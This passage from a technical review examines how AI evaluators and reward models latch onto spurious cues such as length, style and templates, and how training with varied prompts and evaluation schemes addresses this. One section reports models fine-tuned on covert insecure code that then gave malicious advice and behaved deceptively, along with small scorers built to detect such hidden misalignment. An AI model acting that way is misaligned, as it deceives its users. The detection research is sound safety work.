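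*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of such a link in a related task, detecting a language model's false statements. The cue was a feature of the input format, a fixed template, and the researchers controlled how often questions about a person's profession used it. With no link between template and subject, a detector based on the probability the model assigned to the text separated true from false statements almost perfectly. It failed badly as the link grew stronger, and most other detectors also got worse.

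### Worse answers that look better

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built the benchmark LLMBar to separate appearance from quality. It has 419 instructions, each with two responses, only one of which follows the instruction. The researchers drew 100 "natural" pairs from existing datasets. The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that the response that fails to follow the instruction often looks better.

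Each item in the largest adversarial set starts with an instruction and a second one, found by search, that is similar but asks for something different. The item pairs a weaker model's response to the first instruction with a response to the second, usually from a stronger model. The second response tends to be more polished, but it answers the wrong request. Pairs of experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 items, so the correct choice is seldom a matter of taste.

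Huang and colleagues tested their four fine-tuned evaluators and the small classifier DeBERTa on LLMBar. For Prometheus, they used the 7-billion-parameter version. The table gives each model's accuracy as a percentage, where guessing would score 50%. It also includes Zeng and colleagues' result for Llama-2-70B-Chat, a larger model with no evaluator training.

| Model | Natural | Response to a similar instruction | Response to GPT-4's altered instruction | Bad response by GPT-4 | Written by hand | Adversarial average |
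|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 42.6 | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 46.8 | 23.9 | 28.3 |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| DeBERTa | 62.0 | 26.9 | 42.4 | 55.3 | 34.8 | 39.9 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, untrained | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |

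All four fine-tuned evaluators scored below chance on every adversarial set, while GPT-4 scored well above it. Guessing at random would give a score of about 50%, so a score near 25% means that the evaluators favoured some feature of the worse responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that the evaluators are biased towards superficial quality, and that their good results on familiar tests may depend on spurious features.

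However, the way Zeng and colleagues selected the pairs makes scores below 50% more likely. They ran four ChatGPT-based evaluators on each candidate pair in both orders and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. The benchmark therefore consists largely of pairs that mislead ChatGPT, and any evaluator with the same weaknesses will do worse than chance on it. ChatGPT averaged 30.6% on the adversarial sets, even when its prompt included a list of rules that put instruction-following first. The scores show that appearance can mislead the fine-tuned evaluators, but they don't measure how often this would happen on ordinary responses.

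The results also do not show that fine-tuning caused the bias. Huang and colleagues did not test the base models, and the untrained Llama-2-70B-Chat did about as badly as the trained evaluators. Auto-J and Prometheus started from smaller Llama-2 chat models, which may already have favoured polished text. Similarly, the base model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* overrated weak critiques more often if a model had written them. Huang and colleagues also probably copied their GPT-4 row from Zeng and colleagues instead of running GPT-4 with their own prompts. They label it as the November 2023 version, but every figure is identical to Zeng and colleagues' result for the June 2023 version.

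DeBERTa, which does not write text, did better than the four evaluators, so Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training models to write fluent text. But DeBERTa still scored well below chance, and GPT-4, which does write text, scored well above it. Zeng and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on human preferences, and it averaged only 38.0% on the adversarial sets. The preference data may themselves favor responses that look good, in which case changing the type of model would not remove the problem.

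Prometheus did better when the prompt included a reference answer from GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues had the 13-billion-parameter version score each response separately, using a rubric about following the instruction, and counted a tie as half right. Its average accuracy on the adversarial sets was 47.7% without the reference and 59.7% with it. Excluding ties, the figures were about 46% and 66%.

### A scorer trained on secure and insecure code

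LLMBar tests evaluators on pairs that researchers chose to mislead them. A small 2026 experiment shows how cues can arise unintentionally. It builds on *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code. Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developers and users do not want.

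One researcher tested whether a small evaluator could detect such misalignment in a model's responses. The researcher trained two scorers, based on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, with low-rank adapters and regression heads. Both were trained on about 1,800 code examples left over from the dataset used to make the judged models, with insecure code labeled 100 and secure code labeled 0.

The scorers then judged responses from two versions of Gemma-3-12B. The researcher had fine-tuned one on 5,000 examples of insecure code and the other, the control, on 5,000 examples of secure code. In the control's model card, *gemma3-12b-betley-secure-evaluatee*, burnssa specifies that both versions used the same base model and training recipe. The training prompts were also the same, so only the code in the responses differed.

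Both versions answered general safety questions, such as whether deli meat is safe to eat during pregnancy if it looks fresh. The Gemma scorer gave the insecure-trained model significantly higher misalignment scores than the control, though the difference was small by the usual standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from 2025, did not distinguish the two, and neither did Gemma-2-2B without evaluator training. In one set of responses, Sonnet scored every response 15. The Gemma scorer gave the insecure-trained model 47 and the control 12, and the Llama scorer gave them 82 and 35.

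Surprisingly, training on code alone carried over to questions about food and insurance. But the test measures whether a scorer can tell which model wrote a response, not whether the response is harmful. The insecure-trained model rarely recommended anything obviously dangerous, and the differences were often in how it described risks late in the response. There were no human ratings to check against, so Sonnet's low scores may have been correct. The scorers and the judged models were also trained on separate parts of the same dataset, so the scorers could have picked up traces of that dataset instead of signs of misalignment.

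The code tests had the same weakness. On new programming tasks, the trained scorers picked out the insecure-trained model in about 66% of comparisons and Sonnet in about 64%. The researcher read some of the responses and found that Sonnet had flagged real flaws in the control's code. Some "secure" training examples contained placeholder passwords such as "password", and the control had learned to write similar code. Unlike the small scorers, Sonnet objected to this code, which lowered its result even where its criticism was right.

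The scorers also missed kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data. In one case, the control wrote code with a serious flaw involving a command that runs text as a program, and no training example contained such a command. Sonnet caught the flaw, but both small scorers rated the code as secure.

An earlier version of the scorer had failed more completely. The researcher trained it on responses from models trained on different mixes of good and bad medical advice, along with measurements of how far their activations had shifted. It seemed to work until the researcher tested it on the secure-code control. On programming tasks, it flagged the control as often as it flagged the insecure-trained model, and on the general questions it flagged the control more often. It had learned to detect fine-tuning of any kind. Comparing the insecure-trained model only with the original Gemma-3-12B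 would not have revealed this, because any change caused by fine-tuning would have helped the scorer tell those two models apart.

The researcher also added good and bad medical advice to the code examples. The new scorers did about as well as the earlier ones on code but much worse on the general safety questions. The good and bad medical advice differed in style as well as content, and the researcher thinks the scorers learned the difference in style. The researcher did not test this explanation by matching the styles and training again.

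In a follow-up, an AI agent could use an extended version of the Gemma scorer to look for hidden behaviours in other models. After training on 413 more conversations, the scorer did fairly well on unseen conversations showing the same behaviours. But in the agent's investigations, it clearly helped with only one behaviour from its training data and made the agent less successful with another. It did not reliably help with two behaviours it had not been trained on.

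This is one person's work, with small effects and one judged model in the main comparison. It is weak evidence that small scorers can detect misalignment in general, but it illustrates well how easily a scorer can succeed for the wrong reason. It also shows why more data does not always help. Added examples reduce a scorer's reliance on a cue only if they break the cue's link with the label, by including good responses that lack the cue and bad responses that have it. The medical examples probably strengthened a link between style and label.

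### Matched controls and balanced data

The simplest way to keep an evaluator from learning a cue is to make good and bad examples alike in everything except quality. Soligo (2025) describes a procedure for advice data in which GPT-4o writes harmless questions on many subtopics, then one correct and one subtly incorrect response to each. Both responses share the same question and writer, so neither reveals which response is correct. Style can still differ, because a model may sound more confident or write more when asked for a wrong answer. Developers should compare the two groups and rewrite or discard examples until the obvious differences in style disappear.

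Some of the datasets described earlier are partly balanced in this way. Fein and colleagues balanced their story pairs by length, and Singh and colleagues balanced their answer pairs by authorship. In Zangooei and colleagues' pairs, a larger model wrote a response with the opposite label to the original, which removes authorship as a cue only if the originals are evenly split between the two labels. If most originals pass, most of the larger model's responses will fail, and the evaluator can learn to recognise that model's writing.

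Developers can balance only the cues they know about. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to search for others in the training data of text classifiers. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. Software can then compare how often the pattern appears under each label:

gap = P(pattern | good) − P(pattern | bad)

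In the invented training set, the gap for "the response is long" is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and balancing would reduce it to 0. A large gap shows that a cue is available, but not that the evaluator uses it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the text to add or remove the cue and see whether the verdict changes.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses edits of this kind to test evaluators. GPT-4o expanded only the worse response in each pair to about 1.5 times its length, using redundant phrases and restatements but no new claims. This doesn't change which response is better, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the evaluator relies on length. In a separate test of style, GPT-4o polished both responses with the same prompt, which keeps the balance of style between them. When a fine-tuned evaluator is tested, the same tests should be run on its base model.

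An edit can change more than one thing, so it may need its own control. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether asking models for citations made them invent sources. Such a request might also call for a longer answer, which leaves more room for invention, so the researchers added a condition matched for length. Similarly, to test whether citations raise an evaluator's rating of a response, researchers could compare adding citations with adding the same amount of neutral text.

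Balancing training data for a cue can make an evaluator less accurate when the cue carries real information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that balancing for length made reward models depend less on length but also lowered their overall accuracy. On questions where human raters favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. A request for a detailed explanation may need a long answer, so developers should balance length only where the rubric makes it irrelevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that reward models usually rely on several correlated cues, and that correcting for one can make them rely more on another. After balancing for length, a developer would need to test again for reliance on fluency, layout and authorship.

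## Varying the wording, order and language of the input

Balancing the training data keeps an evaluator from linking a cue such as length to high ratings. A fixed prompt template causes a different problem. If an evaluator sees only one template, nothing in its training teaches it to judge without that template, even though the template is the same for good and bad responses and so can't help tell them apart. One remedy is to vary the template during training. The mildest variations reword the instructions, reorder the fields or translate the material, but keep the evaluation scheme and the number of responses the same.

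### How much wording matters to prompted evaluators

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the term "paraphrastic robustness" for the goal of getting the same verdicts from instructions with the same meaning. Prompted evaluators can fall well short of this goal. In a test on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that a second prompt template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so wording was not the only difference.

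Rewording a prompt can easily change its meaning by accident. If the question changes slightly, an evaluator that answers both versions correctly will look unstable. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore checks that both templates in a pair allow the same set of answers, that no answer has opposite meanings in the two, and that both are for judging the same quality. Its templates still differ in more than wording. In one pair about relevance, the question begins 9% of the way through one template and 46% of the way through the other.

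A developer can reduce the effect of wording by combining verdicts from several paraphrases. According to *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, this costs about five times as much as a single run, and a selective version gives 86% of the robustness for about twice the cost of a single run. Training on varied prompts would be cheaper in the long run if it worked, because the developer would pay for it once rather than for every judgement.

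### Training with reworded, reordered and incomplete prompts

Wang and Lee tried this with Qwen3-1.7B and the expert-scored answers about the Singapore Prison Service described earlier. The six criteria were completeness, clarity, interpretability, conciseness, accuracy and relevance. Because there were only 97 questions, they expected the model to overfit to the phrasing of the training prompts, so they varied the prompts in three ways.

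They paraphrased the instructions, for example by changing "You will be given a context" to "You are given a context". They also shuffled the context, question and answer, which can appear in six orders. Order matters because a language model reads from left to right, so it can process the answer in light of the question only if the question comes first. Otherwise, it has to connect the two later. Finally, they used token dropout, which hides randomly chosen "non-essential" tokens in the prompt during training. The paper does not define which tokens are non-essential, though hiding a word such as "not" in an answer would change its content.

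The expert scores stay the same under all these changes. If x is the material to be judged, v the scores, and T₁ to T_K the versions of the template, training lowers the average loss:

L = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(v | Tₖ(x))

The loss is low only if the model gives the right scores a high probability under every version. An evaluator that worked with just one field order would have a high loss on the other five. But the loss doesn't measure how well the evaluator works with templates outside the set, so that has to be tested.

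The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for agreement with the expert scores.

| Evaluator | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained with varied prompts | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no variation, training stopped early | 0.438 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no variation, full training | 0.430 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, dropout in the adapter | 0.407 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o | 0.196 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.107 |
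| GPT-5.2-chat, with worked examples | 0.047 |
| GPT-4o, with worked examples | 0.010 |

Varying the prompts raised alpha by 0.139 over the best run without variation. Stopping training early, a common way to reduce overfitting, added less than 0.01. Adapter dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter during training, did not help.

The paper gives the lead over the best GPT model as 0.23 in the abstract and 0.3312 in the text. The second figure matches the results table (0.5774 − 0.2462).

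The comparison with the GPT models is weaker than it looks because they may not have been given the score definitions. The published prompt names the six criteria and the scale but does not define the scores, and the paper does not say whether the definitions were supplied separately. In the full rubric, a completeness score of 0 means "mostly complete but lacking a few supporting details". A model given only the numbers might score such an answer 1. If it did this consistently, its alpha would fall even if it ranked the answers exactly as the experts did. The fine-tuned evaluator, in contrast, learned from hundreds of scored responses how the experts used the scale.

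Worked examples should have helped the GPT models with this, but alpha fell almost to zero for both. Wang and Lee had used an automatic optimiser to tune these prompts to the task, so the result is surprising and may point to a fault in the set-up. The paper also doesn't report how closely the two sets of expert scores agree, so it is unclear how much improvement on 0.577 is possible.

### Overlap between training and test data

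Wang and Lee divided the data into 90% for training and 10% for testing after they had created the varied prompts. Two versions of the same response, with the same expert scores, can therefore end up on opposite sides of the split. The paper does not say how many versions of each response there were. If there were k versions and the split was random, the chance that a test example had at least one other version in the training data would be about:

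1 − 0.1^(k−1)

This is 90% for two versions and 99.9% for four. An evaluator could then do well by recalling the scores of a response it had already seen with its fields in another order. Recall may account for part or even most of the 0.139 gain. Wang and Lee also cite plots of training and validation loss in support of their method, but validation data drawn from the same split would have the same flaw.

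The safer procedure is to split the 97 questions before creating the variations. Keeping all versions of a response in the same split would not be enough, because the seven responses to a question share its context and often much of their content. Splitting by question would leave only about ten questions and 70 responses for testing, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different questions held out each time. They ran each fine-tuned model only once, on the grounds that its output is deterministic. But the evaluator still depends on which examples it was trained on and in what order, and one run cannot show how much alpha varies as a result.

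The interpretation also depends on which prompts the evaluators trained without variation received in the test, and the paper is unclear on this. If they received reworded and reordered prompts, part of their lower score reflects trouble with unfamiliar formats, and the experiment is some evidence that variation prevents this. If they received only the original prompt, the experiment shows at most that variation improves judging in the familiar format. Either way, the evaluator trained with variation was tested only on formats it had seen, since its test prompts came from the same process as its training prompts.

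Wang and Lee always used the three kinds of variation together, so their results do not show which of them mattered. The results also do not show how much the evaluator gained over its base model. Wang and Lee left out the "base model for Qwen3-1.7B" because it could not produce the scores even after extensive fine-tuning. This probably refers to the version before instruction tuning. The paper also gives no result for the instruction-tuned model before evaluator training, so a retained share cannot be calculated.

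Wang and Lee also applied their method to GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion. Accuracy was 81.6% with varied prompts and at most 79.4% without. Macro-F1, which gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones, rose more, from 56.9% to 63.8%. The best GPT model reached 51.8% accuracy. Wang and Lee describe the approach as task-agnostic on this basis. However, they trained a new model on GoEmotions with the same settings and did not test the prison-service evaluator on it. The result therefore suggests that the training method works on a second task, but does not show that an evaluator trained on one task can do another.

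### An evaluator trained on expert ratings of arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* takes the opposite approach by training an evaluator with a single prompt template, then changing the wording and language of the texts the evaluator judges. It also tests the base model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The training data were LMCA's expert ratings of critiques, and the evaluator's rating comes from the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9, as described earlier.

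The developers first checked how much accuracy the base model lost by rating critiques without written reasoning. Its weighted pairwise ranking error rose from 0.100 with reasoning to 0.108 without it. The error of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger closed model, rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065. The developers couldn't see Opus's digit probabilities, so they asked it for a rating from 0 to 99 eight times and averaged the answers. A single-digit rating was therefore a reasonable starting point for training Qwen.

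They then split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained on each split for three passes through the training data. The trained evaluator had a lower error than the base model on all five test sets. It closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models reasoned at length and their results were averaged over three attempts. Opus 4.8 is no longer the strongest model on such tasks. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Opus 5 had the highest score on an index in which LMCA has 60% of the weight.

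The model improved on all five test sets, so a lucky split of the data is unlikely to explain the gains. But nearly all the ratings in these sets come from Emery Cooper. A few hundred ratings brought the model closer to Cooper's judgement, and other experts might disagree with some of that judgement.

### Where the improvement came from

Most of the improvement came from weak critiques, especially those written by models. On one of the five test sets, the developers looked at critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

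| Author of the weak critique | Number | Base model, average rating | Base model, rated 0.9 or higher | Trained evaluator, rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The base model gave very high ratings to nearly a third of the weak critiques that models had written. Perhaps fluent, confident writing misled it, and training taught it to rely less on style. The way the dataset was built could also explain the high ratings. As *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* describes, the dataset's creators generated many critiques with language models, had the best prompted evaluators rate them, and kept those on which the evaluators disagreed most. They also added some that the evaluators had rated highly, in some cases by mistake. The weak model-written critiques in the dataset are therefore more likely than ordinary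 ones to mislead an evaluator. The developers consider this effect fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to mislead Qwen 3.6-27B in particular.

The fall to 0% is weaker evidence than it seems. After three epochs the evaluator still fitted its training ratings poorly, and a poorly fitted model tends to give ratings near the average, which is a little over 0.3 in the 2025 version of this dataset. That alone would remove most ratings above 0.9, including deserved ones. The developers do not report how many strong critiques kept a high rating. The drop in ranking error is better evidence, because ranking error would not change if all ratings moved closer to the average but kept their order.

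### Rewritten critiques

Writing style is a clue to quality in LMCA, so the evaluator could have simply learned to recognise a style. To rule this out, the developers also tested it on rewritten critiques. It kept its improvement over the base model, which is good evidence that the improvement did not depend on the exact wording of the originals.

The test was not very demanding, however, because the base model's ratings hardly changed when the critiques were reworded. The trained evaluator would therefore keep its gain unless training had made it sensitive to wording. That could have happened, since a large model can memorise phrases from a few hundred examples, so it is useful to know that training preserved the base model's robustness.

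This stability seems to conflict with *The Coin Flip Judge*, where a new template changed a quarter of the verdicts. The difference is probably due in part to how software derives the verdict from the model's probabilities. In a comparison, a new wording that moves 0.04 of the probability from one answer to the other can lower the probability of A from 0.52 to 0.48 and reverse the verdict. On a scale from 0 to 9, moving 0.04 from the digit 7 to the digit 6 lowers the expected rating by only 0.04. Another difference is that *The Coin Flip Judge* changed the instructions, while this test kept them the same and changed the critique.

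The developers acknowledge that rewriting removes only some cues. A rewritten critique usually makes the same points in the same order. If models tend to raise stock objections that would fit almost any argument, those objections will remain after the rewrite, and the evaluator could use them to predict whether a model or a person wrote the critique. This would be somewhat reasonable, since stock objections are often weak, but it would fail on an original critique by a model or a stock one by a person.

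### Mandarin translations

Translation removes more of the original wording, and its results were mixed. On two of the five test sets, the evaluator did worse than the base model on Mandarin translations. The developers suspected that three epochs were too few, so they trained again for twelve epochs on one of the five divisions, split 4. They put a quarter of the training positions into a validation set, which left 262 critiques for training instead of 343. Setting aside whole positions avoids the kind of overlap found in Wang and Lee's data.

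The retained share of the gain, defined earlier, compares the trained evaluator's gain over the base model in Mandarin with its gain in English. Each gain here is the base model's error minus the trained evaluator's, since lower error is better.

| Split 4 | Base model | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Error in Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |
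| Gain in English | – | 0.0348 | 0.0574 |
| Gain in Mandarin | – | 0.0145 | 0.0433 |
| Retained share | – | 42% | 75% |

Training for twelve epochs instead of three helped in both English and Mandarin, and it helped more in Mandarin. After three epochs, the evaluator's improvement was apparently still partly tied to English. Its error on unseen critiques fell with the longer training, despite the risk of memorisation and an almost perfect fit to the training examples.

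The longer-trained evaluator also did better in Mandarin than the 75% suggests. Its errors in the two languages were almost the same, at 0.0532 and 0.0547. The share is below 100% mainly because the base model started out better in Mandarin and had less to gain. The errors are the more useful measure for a developer who only wants to know whether the evaluator can judge Mandarin critiques.

These figures come from a single split, and the gains are small compared with the likely uncertainty. On the full 2025 dataset, the margin of error for one model was about 0.02, which is more than the Mandarin gain after three epochs. Comparing two models on the same critiques reduces the uncertainty, but a single test set contains fewer critiques than the full dataset, so the 42% in particular could easily have been much higher or lower.

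On split 4, Mandarin error had already fallen from 0.0980 to 0.0835 after three epochs, whereas Mandarin performance got worse on two other splits. The twelve-epoch run on split 4 therefore shows that more training can increase a gain in Mandarin, but not that it would turn the two losses into gains. Testing that would require repeating the twelve-epoch run on those two splits.

### Selene Mini and the layout of the prompt

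Rewriting and translating critiques leaves the prompt template untouched. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports a test that changes the template and keeps the responses the same. Selene Mini is an 8-billion-parameter evaluator that the company Atla trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a combination of SFT and DPO. Atla's researchers gave it and its base model the pairwise comparisons of RewardBench under several templates. The text mentions six but names five:

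- the original template;
- a markdown version, with headings for the instructions and each response;
- a JSON version, which puts the same material into the labelled fields of a data format;
- a version called PrePair, which asks for the strengths and weaknesses of each response before the verdict;
- a version with shorter instructions.

Selene Mini stayed ahead of its base model under all the templates, and its accuracy varied little. The paper shows these results only in a chart, without exact figures, so it is not possible to say exactly how much accuracy the model retained under each template. Elsewhere, the paper reports RewardBench accuracy of 89.1% for Selene Mini and 75.0% for the base model, a gain large enough to make the comparison meaningful.

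This study is the closest of the three to the fixed-content test. It uses the same questions and responses throughout and, unlike Wang and Lee's study, includes the base model. Its templates also differ from one another more than Wang and Lee's example paraphrase differs from the original wording. JSON changes the field labels and the punctuation around every part of the prompt, and PrePair changes the form of the rationale. But the task in every template is to choose between A and B, and the rules for choosing are nearly the same.

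The researchers conclude that Selene Mini has learned to evaluate robustly rather than just match patterns. The result fits that conclusion but does not explain where the robustness came from. Training on 16 datasets in a variety of templates may have helped, as may the amount of data (about 577,000 examples) or the base model, if its own verdicts were already stable. A comparison with an otherwise identical evaluator trained with only one template would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not include one. It also does not report whether templates like the test versions appeared in the training data.

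Wu and colleagues found that even the best reward models on RewardBench all became less reliable after small changes to the input that should not have affected the ranking. Adding a regularisation term to the training loss made a reward model more consistent. Models trained against this reward model also wrote better responses, though language models were the judges.

### From surface changes to changes of structure

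A test with reworded prompts is most informative when the evaluator fails. An evaluator that changes its verdict because an instruction says "rate" instead of "score" is unlikely to handle a new evaluation scheme. Passing is much weaker evidence that an evaluator can handle one, partly because it can pass by ignoring the instructions.

When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, the models did not follow the new instruction. Their accuracy hardly changed, which would count as excellent stability in a test of paraphrases.

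A test of robustness therefore also needs cases in which the verdict should change. For example, a developer could have the evaluator rate the same accurate but rude response under a rubric about accuracy and then under one about politeness. An evaluator that uses the prompt should give a high rating for accuracy and a low one for politeness, and similar ratings when either rubric is merely reworded. Neither the conceptual reasoning evaluator's tests nor Selene Mini's test of templates includes such a control.

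Changing the structure of the input also requires abilities that rewording it does not. An evaluator trained on single responses still has only one response to judge when the fields are reworded or reordered. When the prompt contains a second response, the evaluator has to judge both without mixing them up, which Prometheus failed to do. An evaluator trained on comparisons needs a boundary between good and bad to give pass-or-fail verdicts. Zangooei and colleagues point out that comparisons do not teach this boundary, and rewording the prompt would not supply it either.

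To test directly whether varying the wording and field order in training helps an evaluator handle an unfamiliar scheme, researchers could train two evaluators from the same base model on the same rated responses, one with a single template and the other with many wordings and field orders. They would split the questions into training and test sets before creating the variations. They would then test both evaluators and the base model on the unseen questions, once with an unfamiliar wording and once under an unfamiliar scheme. If the evaluator trained on varied inputs did better only with the unfamiliar wording, developers who wanted an evaluator for several schemes would have to include those schemes in the training data.

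## Training one evaluator on many kinds of evaluation

Several developers have trained their evaluators on many evaluation schemes from the start, combining scores, comparisons and labels under many rubrics and on subjects from news summaries to software. The best of these evaluators do well under every scheme they were trained on, unlike most evaluators from 2023. It is harder to tell how much the variety itself contributes, because these evaluators also had more data, newer base models and better training methods.

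### Why a mixture might help

A response that is accurate but rude might deserve 5 under a rubric about accuracy and 1 under a rubric about politeness. If the training data contain only the accuracy rubric, the model can learn to write 5 without using the rubric. If both rubrics appear equally often, a model that ignores them can do no better than assign each score a probability of one half, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. A model that uses the rubric can bring the loss close to zero. When the training data mix evaluation schemes, the model likewise needs to use the instructions to reach a low loss.

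The schemes also supply different information. Comparisons show which of two responses is better, while scores and labels show where the cutoff between good and bad is. Zangooei and colleagues found that evaluators learn little about this cutoff from training on pairs.

The first argument holds only if similar material appears under different instructions. If each dataset always comes with its own rubric and scheme, the model can recognise the dataset from its content and apply the evaluation method it learned for that dataset. It would then behave like a separate narrow evaluator for each dataset. It would do well on tests that resemble any of its training datasets, but might be no better prepared for an unfamiliar scheme than an evaluator trained on only one.

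### Building and balancing the mixture

In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) assembled an early large mixture of evaluation tasks. They converted public human ratings into 102 training tasks with 5.3 million judgements, then fine-tuned Google's 24-billion-parameter PaLM 2 model on them to produce FLAMe. Every example has the same layout: a task description with instructions, followed by labelled fields for the material and then for the answer. One example contains a news article and a one-sentence summary, and asks whether the article supports everything in the summary. The target answer is "No", with the explanation that the article never mentions a concrete plinth.

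More than half of the data were comparisons and scores, and the rest were mostly labels and written explanations. Vu and colleagues treated each rated quality as a separate task, so a dataset that rates the same responses for helpfulness, coherence and verbosity appears under several rubrics. They also added ordinary instruction data to preserve the model's general abilities.

Datasets differ greatly in size, and without some correction the largest would dominate. A common remedy, which FLAMe also used, is to cap the size at which each task counts. If task i has nᵢ examples and the cap is c, its share of the training examples is:

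pᵢ = min(nᵢ, c) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, c)

If three tasks have 1,000,000, 50,000 and 5,000 examples, the largest supplies 95% of the training examples without a cap. Capping each task at 50,000 examples changes the shares to 48%, 48% and 5%.

Developers can also set each dataset's share by experiment. Vu and colleagues used short fine-tuning runs to measure how each dataset affected different parts of RewardBench, then weighted the datasets by the results. A model trained on the new mixture scored 87.0% on RewardBench, against 86.0% for the original FLAMe, with about a twenty-fifth of the training examples, but the weights had been chosen to suit that benchmark. *Atla Selene Mini* collects scores for both models on three other benchmarks, and the reweighted model scored lower on all three. The largest drop, from 74.2% to 69.5%, was on answers to long-form questions. FLAMe's tests used at most about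 256 items each, so some of these drops may be noise.

The verdicts need balancing too. If "A" were correct more often than "B" in the training data, the model could lower its loss by favouring "A". *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) used 100,000 pairs for "A", 100,000 for "B", and 20,000 responses for each score from 1 to 5.

### Merging two trained evaluators

Prometheus 2 also tested a different way to combine schemes. Its scoring data came from the Feedback Collection, which has five responses to each question, one for each score. Kim and colleagues formed all ten possible pairs from each set of five, used the existing scores to decide which response in each pair was better, and had GPT-4 write a new rationale for each pair. The scoring and comparison data therefore share the same responses, 20,000 questions and 1,000 criteria.

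They trained one model on each set and then averaged the weights:

θ = αθ_s + (1 − α)θ_p

Here θ_s are the weights of the scoring model, θ_p are those of the comparison model, and α sets the balance between them. If a weight is 0.30 in one model and 0.10 in the other, an even merge makes it 0.20. This can work because both models started from the same base and have not moved far from it. Before merging, the variant they chose discards a random part of each model's changes from the base and scales up the rest, which reduces conflicts between the two.

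Kim and colleagues report that the merged evaluator outperformed both the models trained on one scheme and the model trained on both sets together. The 7-billion-parameter version also improved on its base, Mistral-7B, under both schemes. Its correlation with human scores on FLASK rose from 0.377 to 0.545, and its accuracy on Auto-J's comparisons, excluding ties, rose from 60.9% to 75.1%.

This is the closest any of these projects comes to varying only the scheme, since the questions and responses stay the same, but the scheme is not the only difference. The comparison set has twice as many examples as the scoring set, so a model that combines the two has learned from three times as much data as one trained only to score. The new rationales also add information. Because both of the tested schemes were in the training data, the result shows that learning one scheme can help with another, but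 it doesn't show that learning two prepares a model for a third.

### SFR-Judge

Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge, a family of evaluators with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, on three kinds of evaluation (scores, comparisons and labels). They used 22 datasets, 17 with human ratings and five with ratings from models. Only four of the 22 appear under more than one kind of evaluation, so the kind of evaluation is often tied to the subject. For instance, most of the datasets on whether a text is faithful to its source use labels.

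They used this material to make 680,000 preference pairs for DPO. About 70% of the pairs contrast a rationale that leads to the right verdict with one that leads to a wrong verdict, and another 15% contrast the verdicts alone.

The last 15% reverse the task. The model receives the question, the instructions and a correct evaluation, and must reconstruct the evaluated response. The good output is the original response, and the bad one is an attempt by the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. The model has to learn what kind of response receives a particular verdict.

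The researchers tested the evaluators on 13 benchmarks, of which seven used comparisons, four used scores and two used yes-or-no labels. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter version without parts of the training recipe.

| Training of the 8B model | Comparisons | Single ratings | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 71.3% | 0.55 | 82.4% |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 0.66 | 82.8% |
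| SFT and DPO, no bare verdicts | 76.3% | 0.68 | 84.3% |
| SFT and DPO, no reconstruction | 80.3% | 0.70 | 84.8% |
| Full recipe | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |

The single-rating column gives average Pearson correlations, and the other two give average accuracy. SFT alone improved the model under all three schemes and supplied most of the gain for single ratings. DPO mattered more for comparisons. The reconstruction task added 0.6 points each for comparisons and labels but slightly lowered the correlation for single ratings. This is weak evidence for reconstruction, although Wang and colleagues conclude that all the training tasks contribute to a well-rounded evaluator. They removed only kinds of output in these tests and did not train a version of SFR-Judge without one of the three schemes, so the tests don't show whether learning to score helped it to compare.

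### What narrower training did to other schemes

The same study includes both evaluators with narrower training and several untrained models, so it provides the comparison that Huang and colleagues' study of the 2023 evaluators lacked.

| Model | Comparisons | Single ratings | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained | 67.8% | 0.49 | 67.8% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 76.7% | 0.27 | 72.1% |
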